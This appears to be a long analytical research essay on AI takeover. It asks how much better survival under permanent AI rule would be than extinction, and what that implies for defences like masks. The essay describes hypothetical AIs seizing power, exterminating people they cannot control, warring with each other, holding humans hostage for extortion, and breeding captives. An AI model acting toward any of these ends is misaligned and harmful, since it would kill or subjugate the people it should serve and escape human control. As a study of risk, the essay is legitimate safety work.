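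Christiano still thinks people could die in several ways. He thinks the most likely is a war between powerful AIs, because a few days' lead could decide the outcome even though it would hardly change the total resources available. Weak AIs might carry out threats or kill people they could not control. Other AIs might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

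Soares replied that he did not expect long wars between AIs, because he thinks a single system would quickly gain a decisive lead. He also said that the essay was only about an indifferent AI, and that he could not rule out with high confidence that people would end up in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them instead of keeping the originals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it first, like conservationists who would remove painful parasites from nature if they could.

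In a follow-up session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, agrees that an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to leave them alone. But he thinks making an AI care slightly is as hard as making it care completely, just as someone would have to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that ran it only occasionally.

Christiano's argument about how few resources an AI would need to keep people alive is the stronger of the two, and neither Soares nor Yudkowsky gives a figure that contradicts it. The remaining disagreement is about how AI systems acquire preferences, which nobody can settle by calculating how many resources an AI would have. Estimates in this debate are also unstable. Another commenter on Soares's essay first put the chance that a takeover kills over 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, lowered it to about a third after more thought,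 and has since lowered it to 20 per cent.

On Soares's view r is close to 1, so if the AI still took power, defences would only delay people's deaths. At v = 0.9 and r = 0.98, a pure mode change is worth 0.018, compared with 0.72 when r is 0.2. If people have 40 years left to live on average and the AI kills them after five, the defence preserves an eighth of their remaining time. That delay is worth almost nothing to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

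The period over which one counts deaths also matters. Greenblatt's figure ignores any extinction more than 300 years after a takeover, which is reasonable for a citizen who wants to protect people alive today. Someone who values the next million years would need a higher r. Zvi Mowshowitz is pessimistic even about the near term, and argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control the future and most of its resources. He describes a gradual handover of power, which is not a takeover as defined here, but people left without power or resources would face many of the same dangers.

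### Few deaths, or nearly everyone

In a 2026 reply on LessWrong, Levin disputes Greenblatt's estimate, which gives a lot of weight to takeovers that kill a large part of humanity and leave the rest alive. Levin thinks that either relatively few people would die or nearly everyone would.

One reason is that people would fight back. If they learned that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and either defeat the AI before it became dominant or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they overflow, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin draws a loose comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and very few kill around half of the passengers. He also expects some rogue AIs to behave irrationally,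 because current systems that defy people are often in a deluded or malicious state. Such an AI might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests and sparing them would be easy.

Levin's overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people. He gives 8 per cent to a toll between 1 and 99 per cent, and 29 per cent to extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. One can reproduce this figure by treating the 8 and the 29 per cent as the takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the middle group:

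(29 + 0.5 × 8)/37 ≈ 0.89.

The argument about sudden failure is more convincing than the one about airliners, because passengers all suffer the same impact, while people are spread across continents and islands. The Black Death, for example, killed a large part of Europe's population without killing nearly all of it. But a country that loses its hospitals, power and army at once could easily go from few deaths to very many.

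If Levin is right, a defence that keeps those systems above their breaking point could decide whether humanity loses, not just how many people die, which makes d low. A defence that fell slightly short might achieve almost nothing. His forecast does not give a clear value for r, because it combines extinction with the survival of a remnant and does not separate deaths during a takeover from later ones. If an AI would eliminate any population able to threaten it, as he argues, r is probably well above Greenblatt's 0.2, but below 1 because the people in the zoo survive.

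### What could end AI rule

Survivors might regain control if a second AI, built in secret or already existing, took their side. The rulers might fight each other, and one might need human allies badly enough to share power. An AI that seized control early might fail to replace its chips as they wore out. Its goals might also change, or it might decide to let people go. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans a whole star after a few decades would take a negligible share of a patient AI's resources. That would be only a partial recovery, since the AI would keep everything else.

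Survivors' chance of regaining control and their risk of dying later probably rise together. Survivors with laboratories, computers and a working power grid could build a rival AI, which is one of Soares's reasons for thinking that the first AI would kill them. Greenblatt notes that an AI without total dominance might exterminate most people to protect its position. A secure AI has less reason to kill survivors, but they have little chance of overthrowing it. A defence that leaves millions of skilled people alive may therefore raise both q and r, while a bunker holding 5,000 people probably has little effect on either.

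*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a "bounded" loss of control, which people could still contain with great difficulty, from a "strict" one, which is permanent. The distinction is sensible for planners, but people living under AI rule could not be sure which kind they were in. Calling their subjugation permanent is a prediction about the entire future, so even a thousand years without a successful revolt would not confirm it.

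Such a forecast is a strong claim about the distant future. Suppose people have a 0.2 per cent chance of regaining control in each century. That adds up to about 2 per cent over a thousand years, which makes AI rule look very stable, but to about 86 per cent over 100,000 years. For AI rule to have a good chance of lasting for ever, the chance of recovery per century has to shrink quickly towards zero. If it started at 1 per cent and halved each century, the total for all time would be about 2 per cent. This could well happen, because the AI would keep getting stronger while people forgot how to govern themselves. But colonies around distant stars might also drift apart and go to war, which would give people new opportunities to regain control.

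A 2 per cent chance of recovery can account for most of the value of a mode change. If permanent subjugation is no better than extinction (v = 0), recovery alone makes v* equal to 0.02. Moving 50 percentage points from extinction to disempowerment would then be worth about as much as moving one point from disempowerment to human control. The two are not exactly equal because disempowered people would already have a 2 per cent chance of recovering. If v is 0.01 and there is no risk of later death, the same chance of recovery roughly triples the value of disempowerment, from 0.01 to 0.03.

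A late recovery would be worth less. If the AI had used up half the resources people could have reached, and value is proportional to what is left, the 2 per cent chance would contribute only 0.01. With r at 0.2 and a full recovery, v* falls below zero once v is below about −0.026, so permanent subjugation would have to be only slightly worse than extinction for the mode change to do harm.

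## How much better than extinction is survival under permanent AI rule?

Suppose AI rulers keep a few million people alive in comfortable towns, and humans never regain control. Two people who agree about what daily life in the towns is like might value this future at nine tenths of a free one and at less than a billionth of it, respectively, because they disagree about what extinction would take away.

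We can judge the process of dying out separately from the state of being extinct. If an AI killed everyone with a plague, the process would involve eight billion early deaths and a great deal of pain and terror. Being extinct would hurt nobody, but there would be no more children, music or science. Some philosophers think only the process can be bad, so they would see nothing wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out over a century. Others think the state involves a further loss, possibly much larger than the deaths, and a few think being extinct would be an improvement.

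If the AI spares everyone, subjugation avoids all the deaths, so people who think extinction is bad only because of how it happens will usually put v high. For people who think extinction is also a loss beyond the deaths, v depends on how much of what extinction destroys could continue under AI rule.

### Counting only people now alive

On views that count only people now alive, v is the amount of life they would have left under AI rule divided by the amount they would have left under human control. Economists measure these amounts in quality-adjusted life-years, where a year of good life counts as 1 and a worse year counts as less. If people would have an average of 40 good years left under human control, and 40 years at 80 per cent quality under AI rule, v is 32/40, or 0.8.

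v changes greatly if only one of the two futures includes a cure for ageing. If free people would live another 1,000 years and the AI's subjects only 40, v falls to 32/1,000, or 0.032. If the AI cures ageing in its subjects and free people never find a cure, v is 800/40, or 20, which means subjugation would be far better than freedom for the people who live through it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shows how strongly these views favour longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only existing people, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Some of his models give each extra year less weight the more years a person already has, which makes the results less extreme. For instance, if value grows with the square root of quality-adjusted years, the 0.032 becomes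 0.18 and the 20 becomes about 4.5.

Few people hold such a view without qualification, because it gives no weight to anyone born after the takeover, whether they live well or badly.

### Keeping humanity and its culture going

Other people care whether humanity continues at all. They want people to keep speaking Norwegian, telling jokes, practising the old religions and remembering the dead. Most of this could survive under AI rule, so v could again be large.

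In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov thinks that if AI companies stay on their present course, humanity will probably lose control for good but live as well as its meagre resources allow. People treat farm animals badly because cruelty makes meat cheaper. A mature superintelligence would have no similar reason to make people suffer, because it would have no use for human labour or bodies. Once it had given people some matter and energy, they would need only a fraction of it to run a good society.

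The argument depends on the AIs caring at least slightly about people. Nesov compares this to how most humans would feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they wouldn't want to die out if saving it were safe and took few resources. A commenter calls the balance fragile, because people would die out if the AIs cared a little less, and the AIs would share power if they cared a little more.

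In another post, *Levels of Doom*, Nesov describes what disempowered people would still lack. A good future, in his view, gives people the resources and freedom to become far more capable if they choose, with no permanent limit on how much they can matter. Disempowered people might have only ornamental roles. The AIs might not let them think faster on better hardware, or might leave them to die of old age against their will. He notes that many people today feel powerless and content, and so see little difference between a good future and disempowerment.

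A bus driver in Oslo has almost no influence over the course of civilisation and may still enjoy her life very much, which is a fair argument for a high v. But she can vote, and her daughter could become prime minister or join a movement that changes the country. Under permanent subjugation, no one could ever change what the AI does. How much this lowers v depends on whether one values self-government for its own sake or mainly because it protects people from bad rulers.

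The answer can also depend heavily on whether someone values humanity's continuation or the people now alive. One reply under Nesov's post imagines a stingy AI that kills everyone and brings humanity back later, when this is more convenient, using stored genetic data, a temporary society of AIs pretending to be human, and internet archives to restore the culture. Someone who wants humanity to continue might value this nearly as much as a future in which nobody died. It would be worth nothing to someone who counts only people now alive, because all of them would be dead.

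### When value has a ceiling

Forethought describes a future it calls "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely and nature has recovered. Most people would think this future contains at least a good part of all possible value. They would not give it up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

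An upper limit on value could explain this reaction. In the version Forethought sets out, value rises with total wellbeing but flattens as it approaches the limit. The limit also prevents a tiny chance of an enormous gain from justifying arbitrarily large sacrifices.

None of the comforts in this utopia requires control of other galaxies, so an AI could in principle provide nearly all of them. Whether it would have to provide them to a hundred billion people depends on how high the ceiling on value is. We can illustrate this by setting value equal to the hyperbolic tangent of total wellbeing, a curve that starts almost straight and levels off at 1. We assign common-sense utopia 2 units of wellbeing and assume that a free humanity would settle the galaxies and reach the ceiling.

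| Equally happy people under AI rule | Total wellbeing | v |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 | 0.96 |
| 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100 million | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A ceiling therefore makes v large only if the AI allows a large enough population. A lower ceiling would raise the figures for small populations, but Forethought points out that if the world today is already close to the ceiling, there is little left to gain from a long and good future.

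The figures also depend on what exists elsewhere. If the universe already contains vast numbers of happy aliens, anything humans do adds only a little to total wellbeing. Over such a short stretch the curve is almost a straight line, so v is roughly the ratio of human wellbeing under AI rule to human wellbeing in freedom. The comfortable Earth worth 0.96 in the table could then be worth less than a billionth, so accepting a view with a ceiling doesn't guarantee a large v. Forethought considers it absurd that the wellbeing of aliens or ancient societies should affect what people ought to do today, and this is a serious problem for such views.

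### One galaxy in four billion

On total views, a future is better the more wellbeing it contains, with no ceiling. Nesov gives about 4 billion as the number of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. If a free humanity would settle all of them and the AI leaves people one, then

v = 1/4,000,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

People in that one galaxy might live very well for billions of years. But Nesov notes that the matter they had would always limit their growth, and that in the very distant future this matter would run down too, forcing them to shrink or stop.

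The calculation assumes that the happiness of a person who would not otherwise exist adds as much value as the same happiness in someone already alive, that value grows in proportion to resources, and that free people would go on to settle the galaxies and use them well. The next table shows how v changes with what is left to survivors and what a free humanity would have done. The scenarios are illustrative, but the number of reachable star systems, about 10²², comes from Forethought.

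| Survivors have | Free humanity would have | v |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 10²² star systems | 10⁻²² |
| One galaxy | 4 billion galaxies | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One galaxy | 40 million galaxies | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 million people on Earth for a billion years | A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 0.01 |

The last row shows that v becomes tiny mostly because of the prospect of space settlement, and that a total view alone is not enough. Someone who adds up wellbeing without limit but thinks people will never leave the solar system could still arrive at a v of 0.01.

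Free people might also use each galaxy better. The most efficient way to turn energy into wellbeing could produce a thousand times as much wellbeing as other likely ways. If a free humanity found it and the survivors under AI rule went on living ordinary lives, v would fall from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Forethought is undecided about whether the differences are this large. It cites a survey that suggests experiences can differ widely in intensity, in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the stimulus adds the same step, and pleasure may work similarly. In informal polls, people also refused a 50 per cent risk of death in exchange for an endless life of the best possible experiences.

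Eight billion deaths matter even if v is tiny. A defence that saved those people and secured them a galaxy would be one of the best things anyone had ever done. Its value is small only in comparison with the value of the other 3,999,999,999 galaxies.

### What the AI does with the rest

The AI's civilisation might be valuable in its own right, because AI systems may have experiences that matter morally or may fill the galaxies with knowledge and beauty. But the AI would build this civilisation whether or not it killed everyone, so the civilisation's value gives no reason to prefer one kind of takeover to the other.

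To check this, put an empty universe at 0 and a universe used by a free humanity at 1. Let a be the value of the same universe in the AI's hands, and assume that a is below 1. Let e be the fraction the AI leaves to survivors, who use it as well as free people would. Extinction is then worth a, because the AI has everything, and subjugation is worth a(1 − e) + e. Measuring both from extinction and dividing by the gap between extinction and freedom gives

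v = [a(1 − e) + e − a]/(1 − a) = e(1 − a)/(1 − a) = e.

The value of the AI's civilisation, a, does not affect v. If a is 0.15, preventing a takeover gains 0.85 instead of 1, but the value of leaving people a galaxy shrinks in the same proportion, so v is still 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This changes if survivors influence what the AI does elsewhere. The AI might study living people to learn what makes a life good, or they might persuade it to treat its digital workers better. If their presence raised *a* from 0.15 to 0.150001, the increase would be worth about 4,700 times as much as their galaxy. Their influence could also be harmful, for example if conflict with them made the AI more brutal everywhere.

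Comparing the average takeover that people survive with the average one that they don't would overstate the benefit of masks. An AI that chooses to spare people probably has better values than one that kills them, and will probably make better use of the galaxies. Masks might stop an AI from exterminating humanity, but they would not change its values, so they would not cause that part of the difference.

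### Two clusters of futures

Nick Bostrom has argued that for utilitarians who add up wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb for anyone trying to do good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An AI that conserves humans as an endangered species is as much a failure under this rule as one that kills them.

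The rule works well if likely futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with a very high value, and nothing anyone does can produce a future in between. Differences within a cluster are then too small to matter. Forethought examines three arguments for this picture and finds none convincing. The arguments also have quite different implications for v.

Bostrom argues that any sufficiently good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Forethought objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change his mind. Even if free societies improve this way, disempowered people could improve only the small part of the universe they hold, so v would stay close to their share.

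A ceiling on value could also produce two clusters, because most futures in which people survive would end up near the top. In that case, a large and comfortable population under AI rule might be near the top too. If so, replacing extinction with subjugation would move probability from the bad cluster to the good one, and this would count at almost full value under Bostrom's rule. Whether v is tiny therefore depends on which cluster survival under AI rule belongs to.

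The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is vastly better than all other likely uses. If so, ordinary human lives under AI rule would rank near the bottom in value, close to extinction, and so would many futures in which humans stay free but never find the best use.

Forethought also objects, more generally, that different groups may divide up the universe. If some of them use their share well and others waste it, the future could have anything from almost none to almost all of the possible value. The same could happen under AI rule. Survivors who obtained 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies by bargaining would have v = 0.01, which is 40 million times the value of a single galaxy. Nesov thinks any chance of a larger share depends on the transition period, before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage. On a total view, a defence that strengthened people's bargaining position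 in that period could do much more good by increasing their share than by keeping them alive.

### The missing term

Following Bostrom's rule can also do harm. In an example from Forethought, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but would also be authoritarian and make the whole future 5 per cent worse. Under the rule, the government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

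To analyse such cases, Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid one, with 0 marking the situation without the action and 1 the situation with it. The change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀)·K₀ + P₁·(K₁ − K₀).

The term before the plus sign is the *existential impact*, which comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The term after it is the *trajectory impact*, which comes from improving the futures without a catastrophe. For the world government, these are 0.01 and −0.05, which add up to −0.04.

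This formula gives every catastrophe a value of 0, which is why it misses a mode change. To include one, let L be the average value of the futures in which a catastrophe happens. The full change is then

(P₁ − P₀)·(K₀ − L₀) + P₁·(K₁ − K₀) + (1 − P₁)·(L₁ − L₀).

The new term at the end is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the change in a catastrophe's average value. The existential impact is also slightly smaller, because avoiding a catastrophe gains less if the catastrophe would have had some value.

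If the Norwegian masks change only the mode of catastrophe, its probability stays at 10 per cent, while disempowerment rises from 4 to 6 of those 10 points. The average value of a catastrophe therefore rises from 0.4v to 0.6v, and the new term is 0.1 × 0.2v = 0.02v. This is 0.018 at v = 0.9, 0.0002 at v = 0.01, and 5 × 10⁻¹² if the survivors get one galaxy.

At v = 0.9, one could object that survival under permanent AI rule is too good to be a catastrophe. If it counts as an OK outcome, the masks have an existential impact of about 0.0199 and a trajectory impact of about −0.0019. The trajectory impact is negative because, with the masks, a larger share of the OK futures are slightly worse than freedom. The total is still 0.018.

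### Why a small change in takeover risk can matter more

Now suppose that a very large programme of defences makes extermination impossible, and that all 5 percentage points of extinction risk turn into disempowerment. The gain is 0.05v. If the programme also raises the total risk of takeover by t, its diversion ratio is 1 + t/0.05. Setting this equal to the break-even ratio, 1/(1 − v), gives

t = 0.05v/(1 − v).

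At v = 0.9, the risk of takeover could rise by 45 percentage points before the programme did more harm than good. The limit falls to about 0.05 points at v = 0.01, and to about one chance in 80 billion if v is one galaxy in 4 billion.

Nobody could measure an effect that small, and almost anything could cause one. For example, a skilled engineer might stop working on AI control to design air filters instead. The effect could just as easily be favourable. If the programme lowered the risk of takeover by one in a million, that reduction would be worth 80,000 times as much as the entire mode change.

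Someone with such a tiny v can therefore ignore how a catastrophe would happen when deciding what to fund, and consider only whether the defence makes takeovers more or less likely. The main exceptions are cases where the defence affects how much survivors could influence the AI or how likely they are to regain control. Even a one-in-a-million chance of regaining control is worth about 4,000 galaxies.

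### What surveys have found

Most people have never chosen among these views, but psychologists have asked some people questions that bear on the choice. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

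Most members of the public disagreed with him on the original question, but not after the researchers changed it. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was the greater one.

| Version of the question | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
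| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover and reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebras and the sterility were meant to draw attention away from the victims' deaths. Both raised the share of people who chose the second difference, although the rise for sterility in the US sample was too small to be statistically reliable. The survivors' prospects had the largest effect. In the last version, humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe and goes on for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, and this raised the share among Oxford students from 37 to 77 per cent. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 per cent chose the second difference even in the plain version.

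One can get a rough value of v from these answers. Let D be the badness of everyone now alive dying, and F the further loss when humanity has no future. If harm is proportional to the number of deaths, and the smaller catastrophe does no lasting damage, the first difference is 0.8D and the second is 0.2D + F. Someone who finds the first greater must think that F is less than 0.6D. Now imagine an AI that lets everyone live out a full and good life but takes away the whole of humanity's future. It preserves D and loses F, so

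v = D/(D + F),

which is more than 1/1.6, or about 0.63. By this reckoning, about three quarters of the British participants who answered the plain question would value such a future at more than 0.63, and about the same proportion of those who read about the utopia would value it at less.

This inference is fragile. The participants gave quick reactions to a short question and may not have weighed deaths in proportion to their number. The survivors they read about were also free to rebuild. Fewer people would probably call extinction uniquely bad if a survey described survivors under permanent AI rule, since more participants called it that when they read about a better future for the survivors.

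Schubert and colleagues also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which is one premise behind the tiny values of v. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly towards yes. But participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so people might move towards Parfit's view if they thought about it longer.

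More recent evidence is also mixed. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66 to 70 per cent of people in their American and Chinese samples thought extinction in the next century would be bad, while 6 to 9 per cent thought it would be good. The reasons that American participants found strongest were the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, which concern being extinct, and the pain of those who die, which concerns dying out.

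Their priorities suggest a more modest view of the stakes. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it deserved first place, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent. Someone who compared eight billion deaths with the loss of four billion galaxies would set a far lower threshold. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked people the same question about a city of a million people. This lowered the threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent but didn't change spending priorities, so the thresholds may be a poor guide to how people would decide.

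### Believing more than one view

Suppose someone finds both the total view and a ceiling on value plausible. She gives a 10 per cent chance to a view with a ceiling, on which v is 0.9, and a 90 per cent chance to the total view with one galaxy in 4 billion. The total view adds almost nothing to a simple weighted average of v, which is about 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. That is large enough to make a mode change worth a good deal.

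But this average assumes that a good future under human control has the same value on both views. She could instead assume that survival under AI rule has the same value on both, say 0.9 units. A good future under human control is then worth 1 unit on the view with a ceiling and 3.6 billion units on the total view. Its average value is about 3.2 billion units, so v falls to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if she gave the total view only a 1 per cent chance, v would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

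Philosophers disagree about how to compare value across moral theories, and about whether such comparisons make sense. Forethought discusses several methods, including one that treats the gap between zero and the best possible outcome as equal across theories, and one that does the same for a familiar difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe today. Under the second kind of method, the theory with the highest stakes dominates. Even a small chance that the best futures are a thousand times better than the total view assumes would dominate the comparison, and a theory in which they are a million times better could then dominate that one.

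## When is survival under AI rule worse than extinction?

The survivors in the previous examples led good lives, so v stayed above zero even when they had only one galaxy. But v falls below zero if the survivors' lives are bad enough, if their survival causes suffering elsewhere, or if AI rule wrongs people so gravely that comfort cannot make up for it. When v is below zero, a defence that only changes how the catastrophe happens does harm, and one that also prevents some takeovers does harm if d is above the break-even share.

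### States that people rate as worse than death

Health economists have tried to measure how bad life has to be before people say they would rather be dead. In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer describes a state of ill health and finds out how many years in perfect health a person considers as good as a longer time in that state. If they consider six healthy years as good as ten years in the state, its value is 0.6, on a scale where perfect health is 1 and being dead is 0.

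This doesn't work for states worse than death, because people run out of healthy years to give up. *Valuing selected WAItE health states using the Time Trade-Off methodology* describes a common solution, which is to add the same number of healthy years to the start of both lives. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives the example of a person who is indifferent between two lives. One is five healthy years followed by death. The other is ten healthy years, then ten years in the bad state, then death. If x is the value of the state, then

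5 = 10 + 10x, so x = −0.5.

Negative values have no natural lower limit. Someone who would give up ten healthy years to avoid one year of torture values that year at −10. Researchers usually cap the values at −1 because a few extreme answers could otherwise dominate the average, but Schneider calls this limit rather arbitrary.

The EQ-5D is a standard health questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, each of whom valued ten health states. The worst possible state scored −0.567, on a scale where zero is the value of being dead. NICE, which assesses treatments for the English health service, adopted the new values in August 2026. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) uses them and finds that 1.2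 per cent of English adults living in private households score below zero.

These figures give a rough idea of how much misery a life could contain before it was worse than no life. Suppose survivors spend a share x of their time in the worst state, valued at −0.567, and the rest in a state valued at 0.8. Their average is 0.8(1 − x) − 0.567x, which reaches zero when x is about 0.59. Their lives would be worse than no life if they spent more than about 59 per cent of their time in extreme pain and despair, unable to walk or wash. If the worst state were instead torture, valued at −10, the threshold would be about 7 per cent of the time, or about three years in forty.

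The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In an older British set of values, more than a third of all EQ-5D states fell below zero, meaning worse than death. In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, a later study for England with a more detailed questionnaire, only 5.1 per cent did. In *Does context matter?*, the British share rose from 12.2 to 24.6 per cent when respondents had to imagine having three months to live and little support. Answers also vary from person to person. In *A new method for valuing health*, 18 of 76 respondents never chose immediate death over ten years in any of the states offered, and two chose death every time.

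Many people in these states disagree with the ratings. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115, or 1.8 per cent, in states that the older British values placed below zero. About 45 per cent of this group called themselves happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied with their lives. Schneider describes a larger Swedish study in which about 45,000 people valued their own current health. Even the worst state had a value above zero, at 0.34.

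This is evidence that poverty, illness and dependence would not by themselves make v negative. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of deliberate cruelty. The EQ-5D has no question about freedom, and elderly Swedes have doctors, families and the right to refuse treatment. An AI could also alter its subjects so that they reported being happy whatever happened to them, which would make their answers poor evidence of how well they lived.

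### Suffering on an astronomical scale

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes Tobias Baumann's definition, which requires severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of a large project, suffering that a powerful agent inflicts on purpose, and suffering that arises without anyone's involvement.

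In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe how an AI could cause suffering as a side effect. An AI indifferent to suffering might build fleets of worker robots or simulate ancient Earths for research. It would do so for the slightest benefit even if the minds involved could suffer, much as evolution produced animals that starve and get eaten. Althaus and Gloor also say that when there are many unlikely routes to such suffering, the chance that at least one happens can be fairly high. Ten independent routes at 1 per cent each, for example, give a 9.6 per cent chance.

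Most of this suffering has no effect on v. An AI that had killed everyone would build the same robots and run the same simulations, so their suffering cancels out of the comparison, just as the value of the AI's civilisation did. Only suffering that requires humans to be alive can make subjugation worse than extinction.

Survival could be worse than extinction if an AI used the survivors as hostages. Althaus and Gloor note that when one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not, the second can extort concessions by threatening to cause suffering. If two AI systems were fighting for control and only one cared about people, the other could threaten to torture its human captives unless its rival withdrew, and might carry out the threat if the rival refused. A defence that kept people alive would give it captives to use. Extinction would not rule out such threats for ever, because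 an advanced AI could probably grow new people from stored cells or simulate them. Survivors would add most to the danger while the fight for control was still going on.

An AI might also breed people to satisfy a preference that its training had distorted. For example, if developers rewarded a system for making users express gratitude, it might fill planets with people who thank it continually while living in misery. Knutsson points out that the ability to create new beings is a basic risk factor, because suffering is relatively limited when the number of victims is fixed.

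Masks would rarely change the outcome in such a case. An AI that wants to breed existing people will not try to exterminate them. If it wants to replace them with a modified version, it can do so after killing them, so the suffering again occurs whether or not the original people survive. Most people saved by masks will live under an AI that saw people as a threat or had no use for them. It might well confine them harshly, but it has no obvious reason to breed more of them.

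The size of a negative v, like that of a positive one, depends on the moral view. On the total view, v is −2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if survival leads to one galaxy of people as miserable as free people would have been happy. The break-even share is then only one part in four billion below 1, so a defence is still worth having even if it prevents only a tiny number of takeovers. For v to reach −1 on this view, the AI would have to fill all 4 billion galaxies with misery that would not have existed if people had gone extinct. On a view that counts only people now alive, v would reach −1 if the AI held eight billion people captive and tortured them.

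The main reason to expect better treatment is Nesov's point that a mature AI would have no use for people's labour or bodies. One reader replies that an AI might preserve humans to trade with aliens, or to show that it can be trusted. That would usually be a reason to treat humans well, but anyone who would make concessions to see them live well might also make concessions to stop their torture, so humans would be useful as hostages.

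Nesov's argument also does not cover an AI that still needs engineers and miners. Such an AI would have much the same reason to force people to work as a slave owner has, at least until robots could replace them. Suppose people have 40 years left and spend ten in forced labour, valued at −0.5 a year, and the other 30 in conditions valued at 0.8 a year. Counting only those people, and comparing with 40 good years in freedom, v is (−5 + 24)/40, or about 0.48. If the AI instead kills them once it no longer needs them, v is −5/40, or −0.125. Temporary exploitation is therefore worse than immediate extinction mainly when death follows it.

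Althaus and Gloor suggest that disaster shelters may make survival more likely but the future worse, if the people who rebuild have worse values or get into more dangerous arms races. This concern applies to survivors who regain control, and it lowers the value of recovery, which the earlier formula set at 1.

### Giving suffering more weight

Althaus and Gloor use the term *normative exchange rate* for the amount of happiness that someone thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. Let k be the weight on suffering. With k = 10, a miserable life counts ten times as much as an equally intense happy one.

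Suppose that under AI rule 95 per cent of people live at 0.8 and 5 per cent at −1. In a free future with the same population, 99 per cent live at 1 and 1 per cent at −1. Then

v = (0.76 − 0.05k)/(0.99 − 0.01k).

With equal weights, v is 0.72. It falls to 0.29 at k = 10, turns negative above k = 15.2, and reaches about −3.6 at k = 50. At k = 99 the free future is no better than extinction, so v is undefined.

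Some views go further and count only the absence of harm. On these *minimalist* views, no world is better than an empty one, though a populated world without suffering would be equally good. A world of blissful people in which one person briefly suffers would be slightly worse than an empty one, because no amount of happiness can make up for that suffering.

This seems hard to believe, but the usual method of adding up happiness and subtracting suffering also has unpleasant implications. By that method, creating a small population in torment is an improvement if it makes a large enough population of very happy people slightly happier. Many people would also refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness they got in return. They could conclude that some suffering is too extreme for any amount of happiness to outweigh, without concluding the same about a headache.

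Even a strict minimalist may want biodefence, because an extermination by AI does not leave the universe empty. Let A be the suffering in the AI's civilisation, B the suffering in a future under human control, and S the suffering of human survivors under AI rule. Moving a unit of probability from extinction to disempowerment adds S, while moving it to human control replaces A with B. The net benefit per unit removed is therefore

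(1 − d)(A − B) − d·S.

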